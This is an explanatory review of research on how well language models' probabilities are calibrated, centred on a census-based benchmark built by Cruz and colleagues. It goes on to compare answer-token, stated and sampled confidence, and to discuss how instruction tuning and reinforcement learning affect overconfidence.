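In 2024, Cruz and colleagues criticised accuracy benchmarks and built a test of outcome uncertainty. They turned US census records into questions, asked 17 language models to answer them, and compared the models' probabilities with what the people surveyed had reported. Most of the models ranked people well by income, so they had learned a good deal about who earns more. But their probabilities were often far from the real frequencies, and two models with almost the same accuracy could err in opposite directions.

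### From a census record to a risk score

The researchers' software, folktexts, uses the American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau survey with answers from about 3.2 million people. It comes with five yes-or-no tasks, each with its own population:

| Question | People in the sample |
|---|---|
| Did the person earn more than $50,000 in the past year? | Employed residents over 16 |
| Does the person have public health insurance? | Residents under 65 with incomes below $30,000 |
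| Has the person changed address in the past year? | Residents aged 18 to 35 |
| Does the person have a job? | Residents aged 16 to 90 |
| Does the journey to work take more than 20 minutes? | Employed residents over 16 |

A prompt for the income task first states that the person answered a survey of US residents in 2018, then lists ten facts about them. With sample values from the paper's appendix, the list would describe a married 42-year-old Black woman, born in New Zealand, who finished 12th grade and works 40 hours a week as a human resources manager for a non-profit organisation. It would add that she is the sister of the household member who answered the survey. The prompt ends with the income question from the census form and two lettered answers.

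The software averages the scores from both answer orders. The income test uses 160,000 people because one person's recorded income can't show whether a score was right.

Cruz and colleagues tested 17 language models: eight base models, their instruction-tuned versions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which has no public base version. The models ranged from 2 billion to 141 billion parameters. The final version of the paper added GPT-4o. The researchers gave the models no solved examples. For comparison, they trained two conventional statistical models, logistic regression and XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees), on 1.5 million other census records.

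### Similar accuracy, opposite errors

The table shows some of the income results, all from multiple-choice prompts. Answering "below $50,000" for everyone would give an accuracy of 0.63.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (trained on census records) | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Logistic regression (trained on census records) | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
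| GPT-4o, tuned | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, tuned | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Yi 34B, base | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Yi 34B, tuned | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

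XGBoost's ECE of almost zero shows that the ten facts are enough to produce calibrated scores. Its accuracy of 0.82 suggests how much uncertainty remains, since even after training on 1.5 million records, it was wrong about whether nearly a fifth of people earned more than $50,000.

GPT-4o came close to XGBoost on accuracy and ranking without any training on the records. But logistic regression, a much simpler model, had a slightly better Brier score than GPT-4o despite being six points less accurate. An evaluator who wanted good probabilities but chose between these two models by accuracy would have wrongly picked GPT-4o.

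The two versions of Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, have the same AUC and differ by one point in accuracy. To compare their confidence, Cruz and colleagues calculated a confidence bias, which works out as

confidence bias = mean confidence − accuracy.

Both versions were right about 70% of the time. The base version was underconfident by 7 percentage points and the tuned version overconfident by 22, which implies an average confidence of about 63% for the base version and 91% for the tuned one.

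The base version's ECE of 0.20 is much larger than its confidence bias, because overconfidence on some people can cancel underconfidence on others.

Three of the eight base models must have been overconfident on income, as measured by confidence bias, although the paper's abstract says that base models consistently overestimate outcome uncertainty and tuned models underestimate it. With two options, a model's confidence in its chosen answer is at least 0.5. The base version of Llama 3 8B had an accuracy of 0.38, so it must have been overconfident by at least 0.12, and the same reasoning applies to the base versions of Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B. The base models' scores clustered in a narrow range, usually around 0.5. These three models' scores were also close to 0.5, but too often on the wrong side of it.

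Tuning raised accuracy on the income task by 4 to 24 points in five of the eight pairs, and it raised ECE in six. For Llama 3 8B, accuracy rose by 24 points, but ECE and the Brier score both got worse. Across all five tasks, the tuned version had the higher ECE in 29 of 40 comparisons. Tuning made calibration worse in all eight pairs on journey times, but in only four on health insurance.

The journey-time task also has perhaps the starkest example of calibration getting worse while accuracy barely changed. Tuning raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 0.56 to 0.57 and its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.05 to 0.41.

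### Nine models with an accuracy of 0.73

On the change-of-address task, nine of the 17 models had the same accuracy, 0.73, while their ECEs ranged from 0.07 to 0.26. Two simple forecasters help explain this. About 73% of the sample had the same outcome, presumably that they had not moved. A forecaster who gave everyone a 0.73 probability of that outcome would have an accuracy of 0.73, an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.20. A forecaster who gave everyone a probability of 1 would have the same accuracy, but their ECE and Brier score would both be 0.27.

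| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 34B, base | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, base | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 7B, tuned | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o mini, tuned | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, tuned | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

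The four tuned models were close to a forecaster who is always certain. All nine models ranked people poorly, with AUCs between 0.53 and 0.58, so strong confidence about individuals was not justified for any of them.

Knowing more also raises accuracy only slightly on this task. XGBoost ranked people much better, with an AUC of 0.74, and had a Brier score of 0.16, but its accuracy was 0.76, only three points above that of the nine language models. Few people aged 18 to 35 have descriptions that make the rarer outcome more likely than not, so better information mostly changes the predicted probabilities without changing the answers.

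### Adding facts two at a time

A model might give extreme scores because it treats income as easy to predict. Cruz and colleagues tested whether scores depend on the information available. They first gave Mixtral 8x7B only each person's birthplace and race, then added two more facts at a time. Birthplace and race alone don't predict income well, so a calibrated model should give almost everyone a score near the overall share of 0.37. The scores should spread out as more facts are added.

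The researchers measured this spread by the standard deviation of the scores. They did not calculate how large it should have been, but the AUC allows a rough estimate. If a model is calibrated and a share π of people are positive, the average difference between two randomly chosen people's scores is

2π(1 − π)(2 · AUC − 1).

Dividing by 1.13, the right figure for a bell-shaped distribution, gives an approximate standard deviation. For XGBoost with all ten facts, this is 0.33. A separate calculation from its Brier score gives 0.32, so the estimate seems good enough for a comparison. The "if calibrated" columns below show the estimated spread for a calibrated model that ranks people equally well.

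| Facts in the prompt | Base: AUC | Base: spread | Base: if calibrated | Tuned: AUC | Tuned: spread | Tuned: if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace, race | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| + household relationship, type of employer | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| + marital status, sex | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| + age, education | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
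| + occupation, working hours | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.30 |

With two facts about each person, the base version gave nearly everyone a score of about 0.37 and had an ECE of 0.01. It was well calibrated in the way that a forecaster who gives everyone the same probability can be. With ten facts, its scores ranked likely high earners above unlikely ones, but nearly all of them were still about 0.37, and its ECE rose to 0.17.

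The tuned version's scores were too spread out at every step. With four facts, their spread was 0.34, slightly more than the spread of XGBoost's scores with all ten facts, even though the four facts gave an AUC of only 0.63. Cruz and colleagues call this polarisation, because tuning pushes the scores towards 0 and 1 whether or not the facts justify it.

Ignorance about incomes can't explain why the scores are spread so widely. A model without information on how income varies with employer or birthplace should give scores near the overall share. Widely spread scores make sense only if the facts are informative, and the low AUC shows that the model could not get much from them. On a benchmark of settled facts, the same pattern would look like a failure to detect gaps in the model's knowledge. The census test shows that it also appears when the outcome itself is uncertain.

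"Regardless of true uncertainty" is a little too strong. Both versions were less confident with few facts than with many, and the tuned version's spread rose from 0.16 to 0.41. Its confidence did respond to the amount of information, but it was already too confident with few facts. The step-by-step figures for spread also come from a single pair of models. In a similar experiment with all the Llama and Mistral models, each added fact improved the ranking, while calibration tended to get worse in the base models and showed no clear trend in the tuned ones.

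### Does a person have a true probability?

These results treat some scores as right and others as wrong, but one could object that no single score is right for a given person. In the invented population used earlier, a man of 50 has a 0.6 chance of a high income, or 0.9 if the description adds that he is a manager. On this view, it is unclear why a model that reports 0.99 would be wrong.

Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. In *On Individual Risk* (2017), the statistician Philip Dawid compares many attempts to define one person's risk. Some start from probabilities for individuals and build up to groups, while others start from group frequencies and try to work down to individuals. He concludes that the idea of individual risk is elusive.

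*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2021) suggests a standard that doesn't require settling the matter. Suppose someone deletes the real incomes from the census file and randomly labels each person a high earner or not, with the model's risk score as the probability of "high earner". The scores pass if an auditor with a given set of tests can't tell the invented file from the real one. An auditor who may only count high earners would accept a model that gives everyone 0.37, but one who may compare managers with other workers would reject it. If the auditor can also see the scores, the standard is closely related to multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group on a list.

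On this view, a score of 0.99 means that the outcome occurs for about 99% of the people given that score, which can be checked against the census records. The tuned Llama 3 70B was about 91% confident on average but right only 69% of the time. This overconfidence is a fault whatever one thinks about any particular person's chances.

The benchmark addresses this problem by fixing the reference class in advance. The prompt states the population and lists the facts, so the relevant probability is the share of high earners among people in that population who fit that description. Cruz and colleagues point out that conventional statistical models don't need the population stated, because their training data already determine it.

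This answers the objection in principle, but the income prompt refers to a survey of US residents, while the sample contains only employed residents over 16. Children and retired people are less likely to earn over $50,000, so the right scores would be lower for US residents as a whole than for the sample. The difference hardly matters when the prompt gives all ten facts, because the occupation and weekly hours make it fairly clear that the person works, but it could matter a lot when the prompt gives only birthplace and race.

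The step-by-step results fit this explanation. When the prompt gave only birthplace and race, the tuned Mixtral 8x7B's average score was 0.15, which alone accounts for its ECE of 0.22. Once the prompt also stated the type of employer, the average rose to 0.38, almost exactly the true share. So the low scores at the first step may have been partly reasonable for the population the prompt described, and the base version's near-perfect calibration at that step may also be partly luck. The finding of polarisation still holds, because the excess spread in the tuned scores was greatest at the second step, after the prompt had made clear that the person worked.

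The descriptions are also too detailed for the test to check each one's score separately. The occupation field alone has over 500 possible values, so few people match anyone else on all ten facts, and nobody can measure what fraction of people exactly like the human resources manager are high earners. The test can only check averages over groups of people.

Varying the facts in the prompt makes it possible to check, without recorded outcomes, whether a model's scores are consistent with each other. In the invented population, a quarter of the men are managers with a 0.9 chance of a high income and the rest have a 0.5 chance, so the chance for men overall must be 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6. If a model's scores were always consistent in this way, and were calibrated when the prompt gave ten facts, they would also be calibrated when it gave fewer of them. Cruz and colleagues leave open how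 far language models meet this consistency condition. The tuned Mixtral 8x7B clearly doesn't, since its average score over the same 160,000 people ranged from 0.15 to 0.38 depending on which facts were in the prompt.

### Gaps between racial groups

Cruz and colleagues compared income scores for the three largest racial groups in the data (White, Black and Asian respondents). The largest gaps between Black and Asian respondents with the same true probability of a high income were 0.17 for the tuned Mixtral 8x22B and 0.13 for the tuned Yi 34B. If a lender used these scores with a fixed cut-off, Black applicants would need a higher true probability of a high income than Asian applicants to pass. The gaps in the other models were much smaller.

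The researchers also compared each group's average score with its actual share of high earners. Base models tended to favour Black respondents relative to White ones, while tuned models disadvantaged them. This comparison leaves aside Gemma, whose tuned versions gave nearly everyone the same answer.

The spread of the scores could produce such a pattern even if a model did not use race. Suppose people have either a 0.8 or a 0.2 chance of a high income, depending on their job, and 60% of group A but only 20% of group B have the better jobs. A base model gives scores of 0.5 for the better jobs and 0.4 for the worse ones, and a tuned model gives 0.95 and 0.05.

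| | Actual share of high earners | Base model's average score | Tuned model's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Group B | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

The cautious scores underestimate the richer group and overestimate the poorer one, and the extreme scores do the reverse. Deleting race from the prompt would change nothing in this example. In the real data, race mattered least of the ten facts for the models' rankings, judging by how much the AUC fell when the researchers shuffled each fact among people.

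However, this mechanism doesn't fully explain the gap of 0.17. In the example, two people with the same true chance get the same score regardless of group, but the 0.17 is a difference in scores between people with the same true chance. The tuned Mixtral 8x22B must have made another error, which the paper doesn't identify.

In the shuffling experiment, base and tuned versions of the same model relied on similar facts, even though their scores had very different distributions. This result and the nearly unchanged AUCs of the larger models suggest that tuning mostly changed how the models turned their knowledge into probabilities and had less effect on the knowledge itself. It is unclear how much of the poor calibration comes from the multiple-choice format, since most tuned models were better calibrated when asked to write a probability as a number.

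### Other data and newer models

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a replication. The study used folktexts to test four tuned models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and an early version of Mistral 7B. It covered 31 sets of records from areas such as medicine, finance and transport, with up to 1,000 cases from each set.

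Models were also poorly calibrated on tasks outside the census. The median ECE was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B, with median AUCs of 0.72 and 0.71. But the errors often followed a different pattern, in that a model's scores within a single task were frequently all too high or all too low across the whole range. Ren and colleagues conclude that the models identified which facts mattered but misestimated how common the outcome was overall, and say this contradicts the earlier finding of overconfidence.

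The two findings can be reconciled. A model whose scores are all 0.2 too high is overconfident when it answers "yes" and underconfident when it answers "no", so this kind of shift can exist alongside overconfidence on average. Extreme shifts also occurred in the census test, where the tuned Gemma models predicted a high income for nearly everyone. However, the newer study does undermine the idea that one correction, such as a higher temperature, would repair tuned models in general. A higher temperature moves every score towards 0.5, which helps when scores are too extreme but can't fix a model whose scores are too high across the whole population.

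Ren and colleagues also tested how far success on one task predicts success on another. They asked the models to predict other columns of the same records, for 316 tasks in all. For GPT-4o mini, differences between the sets of records explained only 19% of the variation in AUC, and the other 81% was between tasks on the same records. AUC measures ranking, not calibration, but the result is a reason to be cautious about generalising from income to other outcomes. Cruz and colleagues reached a similar view from their five tasks and concluded that evaluators will probably always need some recorded outcomes to check a model.

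Later evidence on the effect of instruction tuning is mixed, and it comes from questions with settled answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared base and tuned versions of six models and found that tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average while raising ECE by 13.1%. Adding the standard chat formatting raised ECE by a further 2.7%. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well models identify what a user wants. Tuning made calibration worse in five of eight pairs and better in three, including two from the Qwen2.5 family where it roughly halved ECE. That study used only an approximate measure of confidence, taken from the models' written replies. Even so, its results resemble the 29 of 40 comparisons in the census test, in that tuning often harms calibration but not always.

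There appear to be no published folktexts calibration results for models released in 2025 or 2026. *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, a 2025 conference paper, tested 50 models on six prediction tasks, but it studied how much the models agree with one another. The folktexts release notes, socialfoundations' *Updates*, mention runs on small Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. Those runs checked that two programs for running the models gave the same results, and the notes report only the differences between the programs' results.

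One of those differences matters to anyone who repeats the experiment, because it came from a fault in one of the two programs. The fault reduced the smallest Qwen3 model's scores to three distinct values on multiple-choice questions in chat format, and the ECE differed by 0.265 between the programs. That difference is as large as most of the calibration errors in the original study.

The measurements of outcome uncertainty in this format therefore come from 2023 and 2024 models, all much weaker than today's. They show that a model can rank people well and have respectable accuracy while giving badly wrong probabilities, but they can't show whether current models do the same. Repeating the test would require some changes, because many current models reason in writing before they answer. The package now has a mode for such models, but socialfoundations' *A toolbox for evaluating statistical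 properties of LLMs* describes it as experimental.

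## Do answer probabilities show what a model believes?

In the multiple-choice version of the census test, a model's risk score comes from the probabilities of the letters A and B. A tuned model that gives B a probability of 0.99 may be badly wrong about how many such people earn over $50,000, or it may just be giving the answer most likely to be right. Other ways of getting a probability from the model can help distinguish these two cases.

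Matta and colleagues define a model's belief in an answer as the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if the answer is right. This definition is testable because the prices for all the possible answers to a question must add up to $1, and prices for related questions must be consistent with each other. The researchers check whether language models' confidence behaves as if the models had such beliefs, without assuming that they do.

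### Three ways to obtain a probability

| Method | What the evaluator does | Assumption needed to read the result as a belief |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | Reads the probability of each answer letter | The model gives each letter a probability equal to its chance of being right |
| Verbalised probability | Asks the model to write a number | The model can detect its own uncertainty and express it on the right scale |
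| Sampling frequency | Asks the same question many times and counts the answers | The model gives each answer as often as that answer is likely to be right |

If the reply is a single letter and the temperature is 1, the first and third methods measure the same thing, because the software draws the letter from the distribution that the evaluator would otherwise read. They differ when the model reasons first, answers in its own words, or runs at another temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, a letter with a probability of 0.70 comes up 84% of the time if the only other option has a probability of 0.30.

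A model can also give the same answer repeatedly when there is reason for doubt. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that gave the same wrong answer to a maths question in every sample, although its internal state resembled states associated with uncertainty.

One variant of these methods, P(True), shows the model a proposed answer and reads the probability of the token "True". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) adds a fourth signal, the hedging phrases that a model uses in ordinary prose, and maps each phrase to a range of probabilities.

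### Near-certainty as a way of answering

The strongest objection to tests on answer tokens is that a token's probability may reflect the model's choice of answer rather than its confidence in that answer. If "yes" has a 70% chance of being right, a model asked for the best answer should always say "yes", which is right in 70% of cases. Saying "yes" 70% of the time and "no" the rest is right in only 58%. A model that always gives the best answer assigns "yes" a probability near 1 whether the evidence for it is overwhelming or slight, so an evaluator can't read that probability as a forecast.

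The objection is serious, but the census results don't quite fit it. A model that followed the policy perfectly would produce only two scores, 0 and 1, and lose most of its ability to rank people. The tuned models' scores bunched near 0 and 1, but the larger models still ranked people about as well as their base versions did. Their answer-token probabilities therefore still contained graded information about income, although they were far too extreme.

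The objection also doesn't make it safe to use these scores as probabilities. A lender who reads 0.99 as a 99% chance of repayment loses the same amount of money whatever the reason for the score.

### Asking for a number instead

If near-certainty only reflects how the model answers, asking it for a probability should produce better numbers. Cruz and colleagues tried this with the same census records. Their new prompt asked for the probability that the person's yearly income was above $50,000 and said the answer should be between 0 and 1. The software started the reply with "0." and then took the most likely numeric token twice.

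The table gives income results for some of the models, first with answer letters and then with a written number.

| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, tuned | 0.24 → 0.05 | 0.24 → 0.16 | 0.85 → 0.83 | 0.74 → 0.78 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, tuned | 0.21 → 0.11 | 0.22 → 0.17 | 0.85 → 0.84 | 0.76 → 0.77 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.27 → 0.25 | 0.27 → 0.23 | 0.86 → 0.84 | 0.69 → 0.67 |
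| Yi 34B, tuned | 0.19 → 0.22 | 0.19 → 0.21 | 0.86 → 0.80 | 0.72 → 0.48 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, base | 0.17 → 0.07 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.83 → 0.81 | 0.65 → 0.78 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 → 0.27 | 0.20 → 0.24 | 0.86 → 0.82 | 0.70 → 0.54 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.20 → 0.36 | 0.23 → 0.32 | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.73 → 0.49 |

GPT-4o mini is the strongest evidence for the objection. The probabilities it wrote out as numbers had a Brier score of 0.16, better than logistic regression's 0.18. So the model could produce good probabilities for income, and the multiple-choice format had hidden this.

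The tuned Llama 3 70B is the counterexample. Its ECE on income fell only from 0.27 to 0.25 with the change of prompt, so the answer letters alone don't explain its errors. On whether a person had a job, the same change lowered its ECE from 0.17 to 0.05 and raised its AUC from 0.85 to 0.88, so the model could write sensible probabilities on at least some questions.

Across all five census tasks, ECE fell in 38 of 45 comparisons for tuned models, and four of the six increases came from Yi 34B. For base models, it fell in 19 of 40 comparisons and rose in 20. Instruction tuning raised ECE in 29 of 40 comparisons with answer letters but lowered it in 25 of 40 with written numbers.

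Some of these improvements are less impressive than they look. On the change-of-address task, tuning lowered Llama 3 70B's ECE from 0.20 to 0.05, but the tuned model's AUC was only 0.52, and its Brier score was 0.20, the same as predicting the average rate for everyone.

The written numbers ranked people slightly less well on four of the five tasks, including income. Cruz and colleagues suggest that this is because each model wrote only a few different numbers, which gave many people tied scores. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes a partial remedy. The evaluator averages all the digits the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities, instead of keeping only the digits it wrote. If 0.8 and 0.9 are both likely, the score falls between them.

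### Stated confidence on questions with settled answers

A model's stated numerical confidence doesn't have the same advantage on factual questions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes three earlier studies with conflicting results. Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated than sampled probabilities, Ni and colleagues found token probabilities better for less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues found agreement among sampled answers better than stated confidence. The paper adds that the better method can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are identical.

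Recent studies have mostly found stated confidence to be less well calibrated than token probability. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* found that stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above token probability on the same questions. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidence and token probability were about equally well calibrated on exam questions in English, but in African languages stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.56, compared with 0.43 for token probability.

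*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* seems to contradict the census result, but it asked models a different question. It presented each of the four options to an exam question as the model's own answer, then asked how confident the model was that the answer was correct. For all six pairs of models tested, the tuned version in chat format had a higher ECE than the base version when stating confidence as a percentage. The tuned Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.71, close to the 0.75 that a model would get by always stating 100% confidence, since three of the four options are wrong.

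The researchers then moved the same answers into the user's message, so the model was judging answers presented as someone else's. Stated percentages fell by 18 points on average, and confidence in words, on a scale from "very low" to "very high", fell by 27. The fair price of a ticket on an answer doesn't depend on who proposed it, so the confidence stated before and after the move can't both be beliefs in Matta and colleagues' sense. In the census prompt, the model isn't judging an answer it gave, which may be why written numbers worked better there.

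### Why log loss favours calibration

During pretraining, developers score a base model's next-token predictions by log loss. Next-token prediction is unrealisable, meaning that no model can always predict the next token correctly, because "She ordered a cup of" continues with "coffee" in some documents and "tea" in others. Log loss is strictly proper, so a model minimises its expected loss only by giving each token its true probability. Pretraining therefore combines an unrealisable task with a strictly proper scoring rule, and accuracy-based question-answering benchmarks lack both.

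A trained model won't match the true frequency of every continuation exactly, but Kalai and colleagues give a simple argument that it should be at least roughly calibrated.

Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. Suppose that the model gives this group a total probability of a, and that the group's true share of the training distribution is p. Now multiply the probability of every text in the group by a factor s. The total is no longer 1, so divide every probability, inside the group and outside it, by s · a + 1 − a. The average log loss changes by

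−p · log s + log(s · a + 1 − a).

The first term is the gain (when s is above 1) on texts from the group, which make up a share p. The second is the cost of the division, which falls on every text. At s = 1 the slope of this expression is

a − p.

If the model gives the group too much probability (a > p), the slope is positive, so slightly reducing s lowers the loss. If it gives the group too little (a < p), slightly increasing s lowers the loss. Rescaling cannot lower the loss when a = p. For example, if a is 0.9 and p is 0.7, the best rescaling lowers the loss by 0.154. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to do this rescaling should end up with a value of a close to p.

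Kalai and colleagues compare this to asking whether a weather forecaster's average forecast matches the share of rainy days. This requirement is weak, and they point out that ECE is stricter because it measures calibration at every level of confidence.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) extends the argument to every level of confidence. It proves that a model's confidence in its top answers is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on that confidence would lower its loss. For example, if a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, it could lower its loss by reducing its confidence on those questions. To make such an adjustment, the model must predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give each answer. This is easy when the question asks for the capital of France but hard when it requires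 a long calculation.

They checked this in over 650 tests, drawing 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1 and grouping those with the same meaning. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even small ones. When these models wrote out their reasoning first, they were underconfident on maths problems. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right but came up in much less than 100% of the samples.

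### What later training changes

None of these arguments applies once developers stop training with log loss. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, which uses a reward to make the model's better replies more likely. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is then the model's expected accuracy when it samples answers from its own probabilities. If the right answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" with probability p, and the model says "yes" with probability q, that accuracy changes with q at a rate of 2p − 1. When p is 0.7, the rate is 0.4 whatever q is, so training keeps raising q until it reaches 1, and the model learns to always give the most likely answer. Under log loss, q would have stopped at 0.7. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) likewise says to expect overconfidence from models trained with this reward.

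Training on human preferences can have a similar effect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites evidence that the systems that score replies during this training often favour confident ones, whether or not they are right.

The best-known early example is OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023. Its probabilities on multiple-choice questions were close to its rates of success before reinforcement learning and noticeably further from them afterward, according to OpenAI charts reprinted by Kalai and colleagues. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports the same pattern in newer models. Tuning raised ECE in all six pairs, and the base versions had ECEs of only 0.04 to 0.10 on exam questions.

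Calibration seems to depend on the kind of later training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one trained further on example replies, still using log loss, and one also trained on pairs of better and worse replies. The first two were better calibrated than the third. This comparison covers only one family of models, however, and *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that instruction tuning led to visible overconfidence whichever dataset the developers had used. Label smoothing, which trains the model to give the recorded token slightly less than full probability, reduced the overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy.

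### Calibrated on exams, underconfident on the census

Most base models were underconfident about census outcomes, which is puzzling if log loss favours calibration. However, Nakkiran and colleagues note that a low loss on the training text as a whole isn't enough. It must also be impossible to improve the model with simple adjustments on the particular kind of question in the test. They consider this plausible for question sets that resemble a reasonably large part of the training text. Exam questions with lettered answers are common on the web, but census records rewritten as bulleted lists, followed by a question about income, are probably very rare, so errors on them would have barely raised the training loss.

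The experiment that added facts two at a time is consistent with this. The base Mixtral 8x7B ranked people better with each addition, but its scores hardly changed. It had learned which facts go with high incomes, but not how far to shift the probability of an answer letter in this unfamiliar format.

Averaging each score over both orders of the options treats the options equally, but it may add to the underconfidence by pulling confident scores towards 0.5. Suppose a model with no preference for either position would give an outcome a probability of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1, but the model actually multiplies the odds of whichever option comes first by 8. It then gives the outcome 0.97 when that outcome is listed first and 0.33 when it is listed second, for an average of 0.65.

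A third possibility is that base models need solved examples to recognise the task. Nakkiran and colleagues included five in each prompt, and Cruz and colleagues included none. This can't be the whole explanation, because the exam prompt printed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* has no solved examples either, and the base models tested with it were well calibrated. Giving base models a few solved census records would be an easy way to find out how much the examples matter.

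Asking base models for a number did not solve the problem. On journey times, the base Mistral 7B had an AUC of 0.50, an accuracy of 0.56 and an ECE of 0.44. A forecaster who gave everyone the same near-certain prediction could get these results. A base model continues text, and the number that usually follows "0." in documents may have nothing to do with the person in the prompt.

### Do the probabilities fit together?

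Calibration can't show whether a model has beliefs in the sense of fair prices, because it doesn't measure whether the prices are consistent. Matta and colleagues tested both calibration and consistency. They had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model answer 1,500 SimpleQA questions 16 times each, and compared three estimates of confidence: a stated probability, P(True), and the share of the 16 answers that agreed. P(True) is not the answer-letter probability used in the census test, so the comparison doesn't directly show how well letter probabilities would do.

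| Estimate | RMS calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.778 | 0.559 |
| P(True) | 0.700 | 0.596 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.251 | 0.825 |

The first two estimates were nearly always close to certainty and hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. They were also inconsistent, since the stated probabilities of the different answers to a question added up to about 6 on average, when they should add up to 1. Agreement among samples avoids this inconsistency because shares of 16 answers always add up to 1.

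Another test paired questions that need two steps, such as which country the director of a certain film was born in, with easier versions that name the director. Anyone who can answer the full question can answer the easier one, so a model's confidence should be at least as high on the easier one. Confidence, measured by agreement among the model's sampled answers, was lower on the easier one 31% of the time.

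Stated probabilities broke this rule only 4.9% of the time, but that is weak evidence of coherence because a model that reports 100% for both questions can't break the rule. Matta and colleagues conclude that near-maximum confidence can hide incoherence, and they attribute the 31% to a fault in the model itself.

The 31% figure probably overstates how often the model's underlying agreement is lower on the easier version of a question, because with only 16 samples, chance alone can reverse the order. If the model's most common answer had a true rate of 80% on both versions, the easier one would show lower agreement about 41% of the time. Matta and colleagues describe the drops as often substantial, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them. But we can't tell from a count of reversals how much of the 31% would remain with many more samples.

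Matta and colleagues acknowledge that even a real reversal could mean either that the model lacks consistent beliefs or that it has them but doesn't vary its answers in proportion to them. The census scores have a similar fault that doesn't come from sampling, since the tuned Mixtral 8x7B's average score for the same people depended on which facts were in the prompt. It is safer to treat each of these numbers as the output of a particular method than as a measurement of one underlying belief.

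### Training models to report or sample probabilities

If reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward teaches overconfidence, a reward that also depends on the model's probabilities might prevent it. One such reward subtracts the probability that the model gave to its chosen answer. This penalizes wrong answers more when the model was confident, and rewards right answers less when the model was already sure of them. *SanSi* (2026) shows that, for a model choosing among fixed options, this reward on average pushes the probabilities in the same direction as the Brier score does. In three training runs with this reward, expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.064 and 0.093, compared with 0.079 to 0.100 for ordinary training on the known answers, at about the same accuracy.

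For models that write an answer and a stated confidence q, Damani and colleagues proposed a reward in 2025 that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out. The model earns 1 point for a right answer and loses the Brier score of its stated confidence. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only when q = p, so the model gets the highest expected reward for an answer by stating its true chance of being right. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Log loss would not work as well as a penalty, because a model with a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193. It would do better by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence, for a reward of 0.

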